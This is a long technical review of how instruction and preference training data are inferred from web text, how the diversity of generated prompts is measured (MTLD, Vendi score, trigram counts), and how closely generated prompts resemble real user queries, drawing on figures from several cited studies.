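Suppose the text has a probability of 0.2 after the correct instruction and 0.1 after the corrupted one, both unrealistically large. The odds are 0.25 and 0.11, their ratio is 2.25, and the contrast term before weighting is $-\log(2.25/3.25)$, or 0.37. If the instruction made no difference, the ratio would be 1 and the term 0.69. A long text has a tiny probability, so raising it by the same factor after both instructions hardly changes the ratio. The contrast can therefore only make the text's probability depend more on the instruction, and can't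 teach the model to prefer human writing.

The supervised part of the loss still teaches the model to imitate the text, including its faults. Pham and colleagues had cut many texts short, and annotators found that the model with supervised training alone sometimes left its stories unfinished. The corrupted instructions may also be recognizable from their wording and length. GPT-4 Turbo edited all of them, they are slightly shorter on average (386 tokens versus 411), and a changed constraint may fit poorly with the main goal. A model could learn that human texts rarely follow instructions with these features. Pham and colleagues had not yet studied the effects of instruction length or of the overlap between instruction and text.

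Their main automatic test measures how often a model gives the text a higher probability after the correct instruction than after the corrupted one. With a single constraint in each instruction, the starting model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, did this for 62.5% of the texts. Supervised training raised the figure to 81.2%, and I-ORPO raised it to 98.4%. But I-ORPO trains a model to do almost exactly this, and the test's corrupted instructions come from the same process as those used in training.

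The gains were more modest in the texts that the models wrote. Annotators found that the I-ORPO model fully met 68% of the constraints and the supervised model 67%, but they preferred the I-ORPO model's handling of the constraints 72% of the time for coherence and 73% for informativeness. So the I-ORPO model learned to tell correct instructions from corrupted ones without fully meeting noticeably more constraints. The comparison used 30 generated texts per model and isn't perfectly controlled, because the I-ORPO model trained on instructions with one constraint each and the supervised model on instructions with varying numbers.

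### Rewriting the text first

A developer can also keep the information in the source text but change its wording. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2024) do this in *Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation*, which extends the method of Li and colleagues. They keep that method's backward model and its scoring of instruction-text pairs, then use Llama-2-70B-chat to rewrite each text, given its instruction, as an assistant's answer. This produces one response per instruction for supervised training, with no preference pairs.

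To separate the effects of filtering and rewriting, Nguyen and colleagues trained Llama 2 models of two sizes on data that had been filtered, rewritten, or both. The figures are win rates against text-davinci-003 on the original AlpacaEval, not corrected for length.

| Steps after instruction inference | 7 billion parameters, 12,800 examples | 70 billion parameters, 51,200 examples |
|---|---|---|
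| Filtering only | 71.70% | 87.42% |
| Rewriting only | 73.44% | 90.52% |
| Filtering and rewriting | 74.38% | 91.74% |

Adding rewriting to filtered data raised the win rate by 2.7 points for the smaller model and 4.3 for the larger. Adding filtering to rewritten data raised it by only 0.9 and 1.2 points. With 805 test questions, each win rate has a standard error of 1 to 1.5 points, so the gain from filtering could be due to chance. No model was trained on data with neither step, so the effect of filtering alone on raw web text is unknown. Rewriting probably makes filtering less necessary because the rewriting model can leave out digressions and promotional passages that would cause a filter to reject the whole text.

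The rewriting model might ignore the web text and answer from what it learned in training. To test this, Nguyen and colleagues had Llama-2-70B-chat answer 25,600 of the filtered instructions directly. A 70-billion-parameter model trained on these answers had a win rate of 87.58%, compared with 90.22% for one trained on rewritten texts for the same instructions. The source text therefore contributed something the rewriting model didn't supply by itself, though this could be length or structure as well as facts.

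They also compared the kinds of text with MAUVE, a score that is close to 1 when two collections of text have matching distributions. Two samples of the model's direct answers scored 0.960 against each other. The original web texts scored only 0.034 against the direct answers, even though both were supposed to answer the same instructions. The rewritten texts scored 0.340 against the direct answers.

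These figures support the premise of the authorship objection by confirming that web text and model answers are very easy to tell apart. They also suggest that rewriting would weaken the clue in a preference pair without removing it, because a rewritten text was still clearly different from a direct answer by the same model. Rewriting also removes the person's voice. A rewritten post about the cats might keep the month of carrier training but drop the owner's opinion of the litter tray and any sign that someone had actually made the journey.

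### How a test could isolate authorship

The designs differ in how far a model could get by recognising the author of an answer:

| Design | Chosen | Rejected | Does authorship reveal the label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety pairs (Shi and colleagues) | GPT-4's answer or a fixed refusal | Harmful source text | Always |
| H-MPO (Peng and colleagues) | Source text | Model's version | Always |
| RubricPO (Peng and colleagues) | Higher-scoring text | Lower-scoring text | In about 83% of untied pairs |
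| BridgePO (Peng and colleagues) | Higher-scoring text | Weakened copy of it | Only when the source text scored higher |
| I-ORPO (Pham and colleagues) | Text with correct instruction | Same text with corrupted instruction | Never |

Tan and colleagues' method also avoids the problem, because the policy model writes both answers and the source text only guides the scoring. When the source text is harmful, the clue may do little damage, because the rejected texts are bad regardless of who wrote them.

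Peng and colleagues come closest to measuring the effect, but loss curves and benchmark averages can't isolate it. A direct test would use pairs of human and model texts that people consider equally good, and score each text with DPO's implicit reward, $\beta \log \rho(x, y)$. A policy that had learned only about quality should favour the human text about as often after training as before, while one that had learned authorship would shift strongly towards either the human or the model texts. Researchers could then have a single model rewrite both texts in the same style. If the shift disappeared, the policy had learned to recognise style or format.

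Researchers could run a second check by selecting training pairs so that the human text is better in exactly half of them, as judged by people rather than by the model that wrote the other text. Authorship would then not predict the label. They could compare a policy trained on these pairs with one trained on the same number of correctly labelled pairs in which the human text always wins. Any difference between the two policies would be much easier to attribute to authorship than the difference between H-MPO and RubricPO, where the labels also changed.

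## How diverse are the generated prompts?

A large set of prompts is only useful for building preference pairs if the prompts differ. They can differ in wording, subject, type of task and difficulty, and variety in one respect doesn't guarantee variety in another. "Give me some tips for taking cats on a train" and "What should I know about rail travel with kittens?" share hardly any words but ask for the same thing. "Write a poem about cats" and "Write a poem about tax returns" have different subjects but set the same task.

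### Words and phrases

MTLD (measure of textual lexical diversity) scores how varied a text's vocabulary is. A program reads through the text and divides the number of different words so far by the total number of words so far. This ratio falls as words recur. When it reaches 0.72, the program records the length of the stretch and restarts both counts. The score is roughly the average length of a stretch, so a score of 77 means the ratio takes about 77 words to fall to 0.72.

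Repetition between prompts barely affects MTLD, because the measure starts its word counts from zero for each stretch of text. Ten thousand copies of one long prompt with a varied vocabulary would score about as high as a single copy.

Counting the distinct trigrams (three-word sequences) in a whole set reveals such repetition, but the count also depends heavily on prompt length. A 70-word prompt has 68 trigrams and a 260-word prompt has 258, so longer prompts produce a higher count even if their writers repeat themselves just as often.

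Researchers also count verb-noun pairs. A program extracts each instruction's main verb and its object, such as "write plan" or "give tips", and researchers report the number of different pairs or the frequency of the most common ones. This makes it easy to spot a set in which half the prompts ask for an essay. But "give tips" and "offer advice" count as different pairs, and requests for a cat's training plan and a company's financial plan can both count as "write plan". The method also leaves out questions such as "Is it safe to sedate a cat?", because the main verb has no object.

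### Average distance and the Vendi score

Embeddings let researchers compare meanings instead of words. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 if they point in the same direction and close to 0 if the texts are unrelated. Cosine distance is 1 minus the similarity, and a common measure of diversity is the average distance over all pairs of prompts.

A set of prompts with duplicates can have a higher average pairwise distance than a set without them. Suppose a set contains two copies of a question about sedatives for cats and two copies of a question about steak, and the two questions have a similarity of 0. Two of the six pairs have a distance of 0 and four have a distance of 1, so the average is 0.67. Four different prompts, each with a similarity of 0.4 to the others, have an average distance of 0.60.

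Friedman and Dieng's measure, from *The Vendi Score* (2022), avoids this mistake. It adapts an idea from ecology, where researchers express diversity as an effective number of species. For $n$ prompts, let $K$ be the table of similarities between every two prompts, with 1s on the diagonal. The eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \ldots, \lambda_n$ of $K/n$ add up to 1. Loosely, each is the share of the set that lies along one independent direction of meaning. The score is

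$$\text{VS} = \exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\right)$$

It ranges from 1, when all the prompts are identical, to $n$, when they are all completely dissimilar. For the two pairs of identical prompts,

$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues of $K/4$ are $\tfrac12$, $\tfrac12$, 0 and 0. The zeros add nothing to the sum, so the score is $\exp(\log 2) = 2$, the number of different prompts. For the four prompts with similarities of 0.4, the eigenvalues are 0.55, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.15, and the score is 3.26. The Vendi score therefore correctly ranks the second set as more diverse.

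The Vendi Score can still give little weight to rare prompts. If 91 of 100 prompts are identical and the other nine are unlike anything else in the set, the score is only 1.65. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) introduces a family of related scores that weight rare items differently. For this set, the version that counts every distinct prompt equally gives 10, and the version of order 2, which gives more weight to common items, gives 1.2. To choose among these scores, a developer has to decide how much the nine unusual prompts matter.

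Computing time is another limit. According to *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026), it generally grows with the cube of the number of items, so researchers usually work with a sample. Sampling can hide a lot of duplication. For example, if a million prompts consisted of 100,000 different ones, each present ten times, a random sample of 10,000 would contain only about 450 pairs of duplicates. If the different prompts were completely dissimilar, the sample's score would be about 6% below the maximum, even though nine-tenths of the full set would be redundant.

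The score also depends on the embedding model, and most embedding models mainly reflect a text's subject. A set of 10,000 prompts asking for the advantages and disadvantages of unrelated things could therefore get a high diversity score, even though every prompt asks the same question about a different subject.

### Topics and maps

To see how varied the prompts' subjects are, researchers group the prompts by topic with a program such as BERTopic, then count the groups or check whether a few contain most of the prompts. The number of groups depends on the program's settings and the sample size. Prompts that call for different abilities may also end up in the same group, such as a request for a poem about a cat and a question about a cat's fever.

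Researchers can instead draw up a tree of topics and subtopics in advance and check how much of it the data cover. *Reasoning-Driven Synthetic Data Generation and Evaluation* (2026) uses both this measure and embedding distance to compare real datasets with synthetic ones from a system called Simula. The real data were sometimes more diverse and sometimes less by embedding distance, but they nearly always covered less of the topic tree. Whether real or synthetic data look more diverse can therefore depend on the measure.

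Many papers show a t-SNE map, which plots each prompt as a point in two dimensions so that prompts with similar embeddings stay close together. The method doesn't preserve larger distances, and it tends to spread out dense groups and compress sparse ones. The area a dataset covers on the map is therefore an unreliable measure of its diversity. This area also changes with the settings, and a few scattered outliers can make a repetitive dataset look diverse.

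### Kinds of task and difficulty

The templates that Patel and colleagues made from people's queries allow a more direct count of task types. Their system used 4.3 million templates to generate about 1.08 billion instructions, and most templates produced fewer than 1,000 each. No template produced more than 0.09% of the total, which is nearly a million instructions. The number of templates overstates the number of tasks, because "what effects does (a condition) have?" and "what are the effects of (a condition)?" are two templates for the same question.

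Patel and colleagues also found that the number of templates in use, $y$, grows much more slowly than the number of documents, $x$:

$$y \approx 16{,}891 \, x^{0.24}$$

Ten times as many documents yield only about 1.7 times as many templates. The formula is rough. A billion instructions, at up to six per document, require at least 180 million documents, for which the formula predicts 1.6 million templates instead of 4.3 million. Still, it suggests that adding web pages soon brings more new subjects than new kinds of task.

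Researchers often report how difficult prompts are rather than how much their difficulty varies. Zhu and colleagues scored 10,000 unfiltered instructions from each of several synthetic sets on their seven criteria, and SynthQuestions had the highest scores. But 84% of all its unfiltered instructions met six or seven criteria, so the set is demanding but varies little in difficulty. Difficulty and diversity can also conflict, as in the Simula experiments, where steps that increased diversity sometimes made mathematics problems less complex.

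### How the web-derived sets compare

Three groups compared prompts inferred from web text with other sets, each in a different way:

| Web-derived prompts | Measure | More diverse than | Less diverse than |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynthQuestions (Zhu and colleagues) | MTLD | Seven other synthetic sets and five human ones | Two human sets, WildChat and InstructionWild |
| SynthQuestions (Zhu and colleagues) | Vendi score | The other synthetic sets | No human sets compared |
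| Prompts from Dolma (Tan and colleagues) | t-SNE map | None reported | UltraFeedback |
| Prompts from Dolma (Nguyen and colleagues) | Different trigrams | Alpaca, Self-Instruct and the ClueWeb prompts of Li and colleagues | ShareGPT and Open Orca |

SynthQuestions has an MTLD of 77.2, and the next highest synthetic set, UltraChat, has 73.9. The human sets range from 58.4 for conversations from Chatbot Arena to 86.6 for WildChat, so "as diverse as human data" could describe any score in that range. Part of the SynthQuestions vocabulary may come from the source texts, because Zhu and colleagues let the model copy excerpts into its instructions.

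Zhu and colleagues computed the Vendi score on 10,000 instructions from each set, using an embedding model designed for comparing sentences. The score is better evidence of diversity than their t-SNE map, in which SynthQuestions covers the largest area. Both depend on the same embeddings, so neither independently confirms the other.

Tan and colleagues compare their prompts with UltraFeedback's and AlpacaEval's on a t-SNE map of embeddings from DeBERTa, a general language model, but give no diversity score. They conclude that their own prompts are closer to AlpacaEval's, which may affect their benchmark results, and that UltraFeedback's are more diverse. They say this agrees with what Nguyen and colleagues found.

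The earlier paper supports that claim only loosely. Nguyen and colleagues counted trigrams in equal numbers of instructions and found that their web-derived ones were less varied than those in ShareGPT and Open Orca, which they describe as manually crafted. The two papers broadly agree that prompts inferred from web text can be less varied than an established collection. Their results don't confirm anything about UltraFeedback or closeness to AlpacaEval, because Nguyen and colleagues did not compare the diversity of their prompts with that of either dataset.

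Length could explain much of the trigram result, because the three more diverse sets also had longer instructions on average. The web-derived instructions averaged 69 tokens, those in ShareGPT 264 and those in Open Orca 248, while the three less diverse sets averaged between 25 and 38. Nguyen and colleagues made a version of ShareGPT with the same average length as their own instructions, but they used it to compare trained models and did not recount trigrams on it.

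Real data are not always more varied than synthetic data either. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) had a model list lasting facts about users, such as their occupations and preferences, from their conversations, then measured the average embedding distance between users. A uniform sample of WildChat users scored 0.656, while three synthetic datasets scored 0.649, 0.689 and 0.706. Many of the WildChat users were alike, including a large group who only discussed coding. After Zhang and colleagues filtered the users and selected 5,000 for variety, that subset scored 0.737.

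These scores describe users rather than prompts, and they depend on facts that a model extracted with many errors. WildChat also has the highest MTLD in Zhu and colleagues' comparison, so a collection can have a rich vocabulary even when its users are fairly similar. A developer who samples real conversations at random will mainly get the most common uses.

### How varied texts lead to similar questions

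Tan and colleagues' source texts cover technology, health, education, politics, entertainment, law and history, among other subjects. The prompts generated from them nevertheless appeared less varied than UltraFeedback's. Some variety can disappear when a model turns each text into a question.

A model generated the general question about judging a long novel for a book club from the review of *The Goldfinch*, but it could have generated the same question from reviews of many other long novels. Requiring questions to make sense without their source text can encourage such general questions, because leaving out details is an easy way to meet the requirement.

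The seed data used to train a backward model, or the fixed wording of a direct request, also tends to make the questions more alike in form. Selection can reduce diversity further, as it probably did when Zhu and colleagues kept the highest-scoring instructions in each topic.

Language models also tend to give the most typical answer to a request. *Multi-Sample Prompting and Actor-Critic Prompt Optimization for Diverse Synthetic Data Generation* (El-Hajjami and Salinesi, 2025) cites research that traces this tendency to training on human preference data, because annotators favour familiar text. If a developer asks for one item at a time, the model generates each without reference to the earlier ones and often produces similar items.

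El-Hajjami and Salinesi therefore asked for 20 items in one request, so that the model could take its earlier items into account. Compared with single requests, this reduced the repetition of trigrams across items by 25–28% and the average similarity of their embeddings by 22–28%. They generated software requirements from short specifications, not from web texts. In instruction inference, a developer could put several source texts in one request, or ask for several questions about each text and keep the least typical. The benefit might be smaller, since different texts already give the model different material.

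### Does diversity predict training value?

Higher diversity can mean worse data, since random strings of words would have a high trigram count. *SynAE* (2026), a study of synthetic test data for AI agents that use software tools, generated some tasks by blanking out parts of real ones and having a model fill them in. More blanks made the tasks more diverse but less faithful to the originals.

El-Hajjami and Salinesi measured diversity and usefulness separately. They used GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to write 500 requirements for each label in four classification tasks, such as separating security requirements from others. They trained BERT, a small language model, to classify requirements and tested it on real ones. In a third condition, they had a model repeatedly revise the request to increase the average embedding distance between the generated requirements. The table gives F1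 scores, which combine precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | One item per request | 20 items per request | 20 items, request optimised for diversity | Real training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 0.325 | 0.763 | 0.718 | 0.685 |
| Functional or not | 0.365 | 0.425 | 0.750 | 0.845 |
| Quality | 0.430 | 0.590 | 0.609 | 0.688 |
| Defects | 0.414 | 0.526 | 0.448 | 0.372 |

Asking for 20 items improved both diversity and classifier performance in every task. Optimising for diversity changed the classifier's F1 by +32.5, +1.9, −4.5 and −7.8 points. El-Hajjami and Salinesi report that it reduced repeated trigrams by 10–19% in all four tasks, although their figures for the functional task work out at 7%. The functional task had the largest gain in F1, while the security task had the largest reduction in repetition (19%) and a lower F1. The optimisation barely changed the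 average embedding similarity of the finished datasets, even though it was meant to increase embedding distance.

Some of these differences are uncertain. The drop for security, for example, is about as large as the variation between training runs. The experiment also concerns classifiers, which need examples near the boundary between two labels, and general variety doesn't provide those. The experiment shows that a developer can increase a diversity score without improving the trained model, but not how often this would happen with a chat model.

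Other recent tests give more support to diversity:

- *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning* (2025) tests existing measures on instruction data and proposes a new one, NovelSum. This combines the distances between examples with the density of information around them, and it correlated better with model performance than the earlier measures. The tests covered only two models, Qwen-2.5-7B and LLaMA-3-8B, on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval.
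- *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.973 between diversity and test accuracy for a one-billion-parameter Llama model trained on seven sets of synthetic mathematics problems. The sets differed in the share of the original training problems available as seeds, so anything else that varied with this share would also have correlated with accuracy.
- *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) concerns data for training detectors of unwanted behaviour, such as flattery. Adding a diversity term to a score for success and coherence made it a more consistent predictor of the detector's accuracy, but no correlation exceeded 0.49.

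The strongest result comes from a narrow set of problems that differ in a controlled way, whereas public instruction datasets also differ in size, difficulty and answer quality. Zhu and colleagues report MTLD and AlpacaEval 2 results for nine datasets used to train LLaMA-3-8B. The rank correlation between MTLD and the length-controlled win rate is only 0.15. It rises to 0.48 without MAmmoTH2, a web-derived set with the lowest MTLD (53.0) but a win rate of 18.5%, just behind SynthQuestions at 18.9%.

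MAmmoTH2 had advantages unrelated to diversity. It contains ten million examples, and its model received further training on mathematics and code. When Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 100,000 examples from each set, the model scored 11.4% with MAmmoTH2 and 17.3% with SynthQuestions.

They also made the comparison closest to preference data. Starting from their SynthQuestions model, they ran DPO with 100,000 prompts from each of four synthetic sets. One model answered all the prompts and one reward model ranked the answers, so only the prompts differed. The win rates, not corrected for length, follow the order of the MTLD scores:

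| Source of the prompts | MTLD | Win rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| MAmmoTH2 | 53.0 | 28.5% |
| GenQA | 58.8 | 28.5% |
| OpenHermes | 60.1 | 28.9% |
| SynthQuestions | 77.2 | 33.8% |

The first three results are practically equal, so the apparent trend depends on SynthQuestions alone. Its prompts were also the most difficult, and the model had already trained on the same dataset. Diversity may have contributed to the gain, but this comparison can't separate it from those advantages.

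Nguyen and colleagues found that instructions with more varied wording don't always produce a strong model. They took 12,800 instructions from each of several sets, had Llama-2-70B-chat answer them, and trained a smaller model on each set. Open Orca's instructions contained more distinct trigrams than the web-derived ones but did not produce a strong model. They suggest that Open Orca's tasks were too limited and repetitive. InsTag, a model that labels the subjects and intentions in a prompt, assigned an average of 3.5 labels to each Open Orca instruction and 5.6 to each filtered web-derived one, although Open Orca's were more than three times as long.

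Tan and colleagues' results are also evidence against a simple link between prompt diversity and win rate. With Prometheus 2 as the reward model and no source texts as references, their prompts led to a length-controlled win rate of 31.1%, compared with 26.6% for UltraFeedback's supposedly more diverse prompts. With Skywork, their prompts led to 14.8% and UltraFeedback's to 30.9%. The 30.9% figure may be a copying error, because the paper reports the same win rates and answer length for a different experiment. If it is correct, the choice of reward model mattered more than any difference in diversity between the two sets of prompts.

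## How closely do the generated prompts resemble what people ask?

A set of prompts can be highly varied and still contain little that anyone would ask. A single prompt is realistic if it could pass as something a person typed, and a set is realistic if its mix of topics, lengths, clarity and purposes matches what people send. A set can meet one of these standards without meeting the other. For example, it could have the right share of travel questions, at the right average length, while every one reads like an exam question.

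### Raters, judges and classifiers

The most direct test is to have people rate the prompts. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *PQR* with questions for a shopping assistant. They wanted questions that would make the assistant fail but that a shopper might still ask. Experts rated the realism of 50 questions from each of five generation methods, along with real shoppers' questions, on a scale from 1 to 3. The real questions averaged 2.69, and the five methods averaged between 1.51 and 2.50. The experts agreed only moderately, so one person's rating of one prompt is a rough guide.

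Ratings by people are slow and expensive, so Lu and colleagues also had three language models from different companies score the prompts from 1 to 5, and averaged the results. These scores had a correlation of 0.73 with people's ratings. Real questions scored 4.51, and the averages for the generated ones ranged from 1.83 to 3.81.

A judge with that correlation can separate stilted questions from natural ones, but it can get close comparisons wrong. The models scored GEPA, an existing method, higher than PQR, the new one (3.81 to 3.66), while the experts preferred PQR (2.50 to 2.24). PQR also adds deliberate spelling mistakes, such as "audo inputs" in a question about a television. These mistakes can make a prompt look human without making a shopper more likely to want the answer.

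*Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (Jeong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) defines realism more narrowly. Its judge, GPT-5 mini, scored each message from 1 to 5 on brevity, informality and information pacing (revealing details gradually instead of all at once). Thirty people rated 200 generated requests on the same scales. Their ratings correlated with the judge's at 0.80 overall but only 0.44 for informality.

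Under this definition, a long message can't score well even if a person wrote it, for example by pasting in a contract and listing five numbered requirements. The score can also rise for the wrong reason. When Jeong and colleagues adjusted a model's internal activations to make it write more like a user, the score was still rising at the strongest setting, even though the messages were extremely short and mostly repeated the wording of the task.

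A classifier doesn't need a definition of realism. Researchers train it to tell real prompts from generated ones, then test it on prompts it hasn't seen. If $s(x)$ is the classifier's estimate that prompt $x$ is generated, the usual measure of its success is the area under the curve (AUC):

$$\text{AUC} = P\big(s(x_{\text{gen}}) > s(x_{\text{real}})\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, P\big(s(x_{\text{gen}}) = s(x_{\text{real}})\big)$$

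The AUC is the probability that the classifier gives a random generated prompt a higher score than a random real one, counting ties as half. Suppose two generated prompts score 0.9 and 0.5, and two real ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The generated prompt scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. An AUC of 1 means the classifier always separates the two kinds, and 0.5 means it does no better than chance.

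The classifier can use any difference between the two sets, including their subjects. If the generated set has more questions about novels, that alone can raise the AUC, even if a person could have written every question. Researchers who want to test the wording therefore have to keep the subjects the same. An AUC of 0.5 shows only that one particular classifier could not separate the two sets, and a stronger classifier might still be able to.

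### Measured gaps in search and simulation

The recent measurements come from search systems and simulated users. None of them tests a preference dataset.

In *The Coverage Illusion*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) studied a question-answering system for the Danish National Encyclopedia. They took 1,000 queries from its logs and had GPT-5.2 write others from the encyclopedia's articles. A second model then rewrote the generated queries, once as keywords and once as natural questions.

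Kucia and Gawlik (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, worked on a chatbot for a faculty of Warsaw University of Technology. They used a Google tool to generate 1,851 questions from the faculty's web pages and documents. For comparison, they asked 89 students which questions they had recently needed answered, and collected 322.

In *AUTOSIM*, Zerhoudi, Mitrovic and Granitzer (2026) had a model play the user of a conversational search system. They compared its messages with those in TREC iKAT, a public collection for testing such systems.

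| Study | Origin of the real messages | Average length, real | Average length, generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hussain and Nielbo | Search logs | 7 words | 10–20 words |
| Kucia and Gawlik | Student survey | 6.8 words | 15.7 words |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | Organisers of the test collection | 12.8 words | 37.5 words |

Only the Danish queries come from people using a live system. The students recalled their questions for a survey, and TREC iKAT's organisers wrote its messages.

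In these examples, the generated prompts are longer and more detailed than the ones people wrote. Students wrote "Timetable?" and "Session end date?", while the Google tool wrote "What administrative conditions must a student meet to register for the next semester?" A visitor to the encyclopaedia typed the Danish for "human anatomy", while GPT-5.2 asked whether impressionism differs fundamentally from earlier European painting styles and asked for a brief reason.

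Making the generated messages shorter doesn't remove the difference. The keyword version of the request about impressionism, "impressionism French painting 19th-century style", is short but contains several facts about the subject. Zerhoudi and colleagues tried telling their model to keep messages to about 12 words and skip the pleasantries, showing it real messages as examples, and using an automated search for better instructions. With the examples, the average length fell to 12.3 words, close to the real average, but a classifier still separated the generated messages from real ones with an AUC of 0.94. The lowest AUC from any change to the prompt was about 0.85.

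Training worked much better. When Zerhoudi and colleagues fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter model on real messages from the collection, the AUC fell to 0.45. A stronger classifier scored 0.94 on the untrained model's messages but 0.51 on the fine-tuned model's.

Zerhoudi and colleagues also had three annotators try to pick out the simulated user in 30 trials. The annotators were right 28 to 30 times with the untrained model and 4 to 11 times with the fine-tuned one. The researchers conclude that a person can't tell the fine-tuned model from a real user. But guessing would give about 15 correct answers, so an annotator who is wrong 26 times out of 30 has probably noticed a consistent difference and misread it. The organisers' messages may have sounded less natural than the model's.

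Individual messages from the fine-tuned model can also pass as real, even though the set has a narrower vocabulary than the real messages. The generated messages varied in length as much as the real ones, but 54% of their two-word sequences were distinct, compared with 84% in the real messages.

Jeong and colleagues made the comparison closest to ordinary chatbot use. They took 1,000 English conversations from WildChat, hid the last user message in each, and had GPT-5 write the most likely message given the preceding conversation. In the 998 usable pairs, the real messages averaged 4.07 for user-likeness and GPT-5's averaged 2.94. The real message scored higher in 63.2% of pairs and lower in 11.8%. The gap was largest for information pacing, at 1.56 points, because the model tended to put everything into one message. These are later messages, though, and people usually need to give more detail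 in an opening prompt, which has no earlier context.

The finding about length may not apply to preference data. The web-derived instructions of Nguyen and colleagues were much shorter than those in ShareGPT. People paste code, drafts and articles into chatbots but rarely into search boxes.

The difficulty of changing a model's style by instruction is more likely to apply. A model writing as a user tends to write complete, polite and fully specified requests, and telling it to be brief mainly shortens them. Tan and colleagues rely on such instructions, as do Zhu and colleagues when they have a model imagine the user first. A backward model trained on human instructions is closer to the fine-tuned simulator and may produce more natural prompts, although Li and colleagues had few examples to train theirs on. Patel and colleagues take most of their wording from real queries, which should help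 with style even when the filled template fits its document badly.

### Questions that start from a document

Some differences between generated prompts and real ones are unrelated to style and arise because the model starts with a document and works back to a question, while a person starts with a problem and may not know whether any document addresses it.

A question inferred from a document should have an answer in that document, but Kucia and Gawlik could find no page with an answer for 157 of the 322 student questions (49%). Some required live information or details about the student, and others were too vague to match to a page. Zerhoudi and colleagues found a similar difference on the harder of their two collections, where real users' queries retrieved nothing relevant on 86% of turns. The untrained simulator's query retrieved a relevant passage on 57% of those turns.

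Developers who test a search system on generated questions can therefore misjudge it, though not always in the same direction. In Warsaw, the right page appeared among the first five results for 82–90% of generated questions but only 53–55% of real ones, so the system looked better than it was. In the Danish encyclopaedia, judging by the generated queries, over 90% of searches needed a language model to expand or rewrite the query first, but only 27.8% of real queries did under the system's own rules. Many real queries just named a topic, and an ordinary keyword search could find the article.

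The answerability filter deliberately removes unanswerable questions from the preference data. But people do send messages like "Timetable?", which a policy model can't usefully answer without more context. A policy model trained only on complete, answerable questions gets no practice at asking which course a student is taking, or at explaining that it can't see today's timetable.

Generated questions also spread more evenly over the documents than people's questions do. Among the student questions that had a source, 25.3% led to a single page, the academic calendar, and the top three pages accounted for 44.4%. The top three sources of the generated questions accounted for 15.1%. The topics differed as well:

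| Topic | Share of student questions | Share of generated questions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class schedule | 27.0% | 8.3% | 3.3 |
| Academic calendar | 7.5% | None | – |
| Internships | 2.2% | 9.7% | 0.23 |
| Thesis procedures | 1.2% | 6.3% | 0.19 |

Kucia and Gawlik found a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.203 bits between the real and generated topics, on a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap). Random samples of 165 generated questions differed from the full generated set by only 0.016 bits on average, so the difference in size between the real and generated sets doesn't explain the gap. Such a sample covered 93% of the topics in the full generated set. Generating more questions therefore brought in more documents but hardly any new kinds of need, as with the templates of Patel and colleagues.

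A developer can correct part of this by weighting. If $p_{\text{people}}(c)$ and $p_{\text{gen}}(c)$ are the shares of topic $c$ in the two sets, each generated question gets the weight

$$w(c) = \frac{p_{\text{people}}(c)}{p_{\text{gen}}(c)}$$

which is the ratio in the last column. Each question about the class schedule then counts 3.3 times and each question about internships 0.23 times. But no weight can restore the questions about the academic calendar, because the generated set has none. The method also requires a sample of real questions, and a developer who infers prompts from web text may not have one.

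Prompts that exactly match the topics people ask about may not be best for training. A set that closely follows what people ask will usually be less diverse. Thousands of near-identical questions about timetables would add little, and rare questions still need good answers.

### Knowing the answer before asking

A model that has read the document can also put parts of the answer into the question. Ma, Wanyan and colleagues (2026) studied this in search queries in *The "Curse of Knowledge" in LLM Query Simulation*. Economists use "curse of knowledge" to mean that well-informed people struggle to ignore what they know when predicting what others will do. People who haven't searched yet have only their situation and what they already know to draw on, so a generated query is not a realistic first query if it contains terms they could learn only from the results.

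In one example, someone's friend is worried about mad cow disease after a trip to the UK. A person might search for "mad cow disease symptoms in humans", but a model wrote a query that included "prion disease" and "variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob", terms the person would probably discover by searching.

To measure such leaks, Ma and colleagues used a public collection of 100 topics. Each has a short description of a person's situation, documents that assessors judged for relevance, and on average 108 queries from crowd workers who had read only the description. Eight language models then wrote 77,004 queries for the same topics. Ma and colleagues flagged a term as a possible leak if it met all of these conditions:

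- No worker had used it for that topic.
- The description did not contain or support it.
- It was prominent in the relevant documents and appeared in at least two of them.
- It was not a common or generic word.

Flagged terms made up 7.40% of the non-generic terms in the models' queries and appeared in 97 of the 100 topics. The share depended on what the model received:

| What the model received | Flagged share of terms |
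|---|---|
| The description, with an instruction to write as an expert | 5.60% |
| The description, with a warning against unsupported terms | 6.28% |
| The description alone | 6.84% |
| The description and excerpts from relevant documents | 8.02% |
| The description and ten key terms from relevant documents | 10.16% |

The instruction to write as an expert seems to help only because it made the queries longer, so flagged terms made up a smaller share of the words. Of those queries, 41.5% contained at least one flagged term, compared with 33.5% for the description alone. The warning reduced the leaks, but 20.7% of the queries written with it still contained a flagged term.

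The condition with excerpts is the most similar to instruction inference. It raised the share by only 1.2 points over the description alone, so most of the leaked terms came from what the models already knew. In instruction inference, however, the model usually has no independent description of a person's situation and has to build the whole question from the document, so the leak could easily be larger.

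The flag is also imprecise. Reviewers judged that only 45.5% of 220 flagged terms required research, though counting terms that someone might know from personal experience raises the share to 68.2%. If the 45.5% rate held for all flagged terms, real leaks would make up about 3.4% of terms instead of 7.4%. The method also can't compare models with people, because a term is flagged only if it is missing from the workers' queries. Another hundred workers might have used some of these terms.

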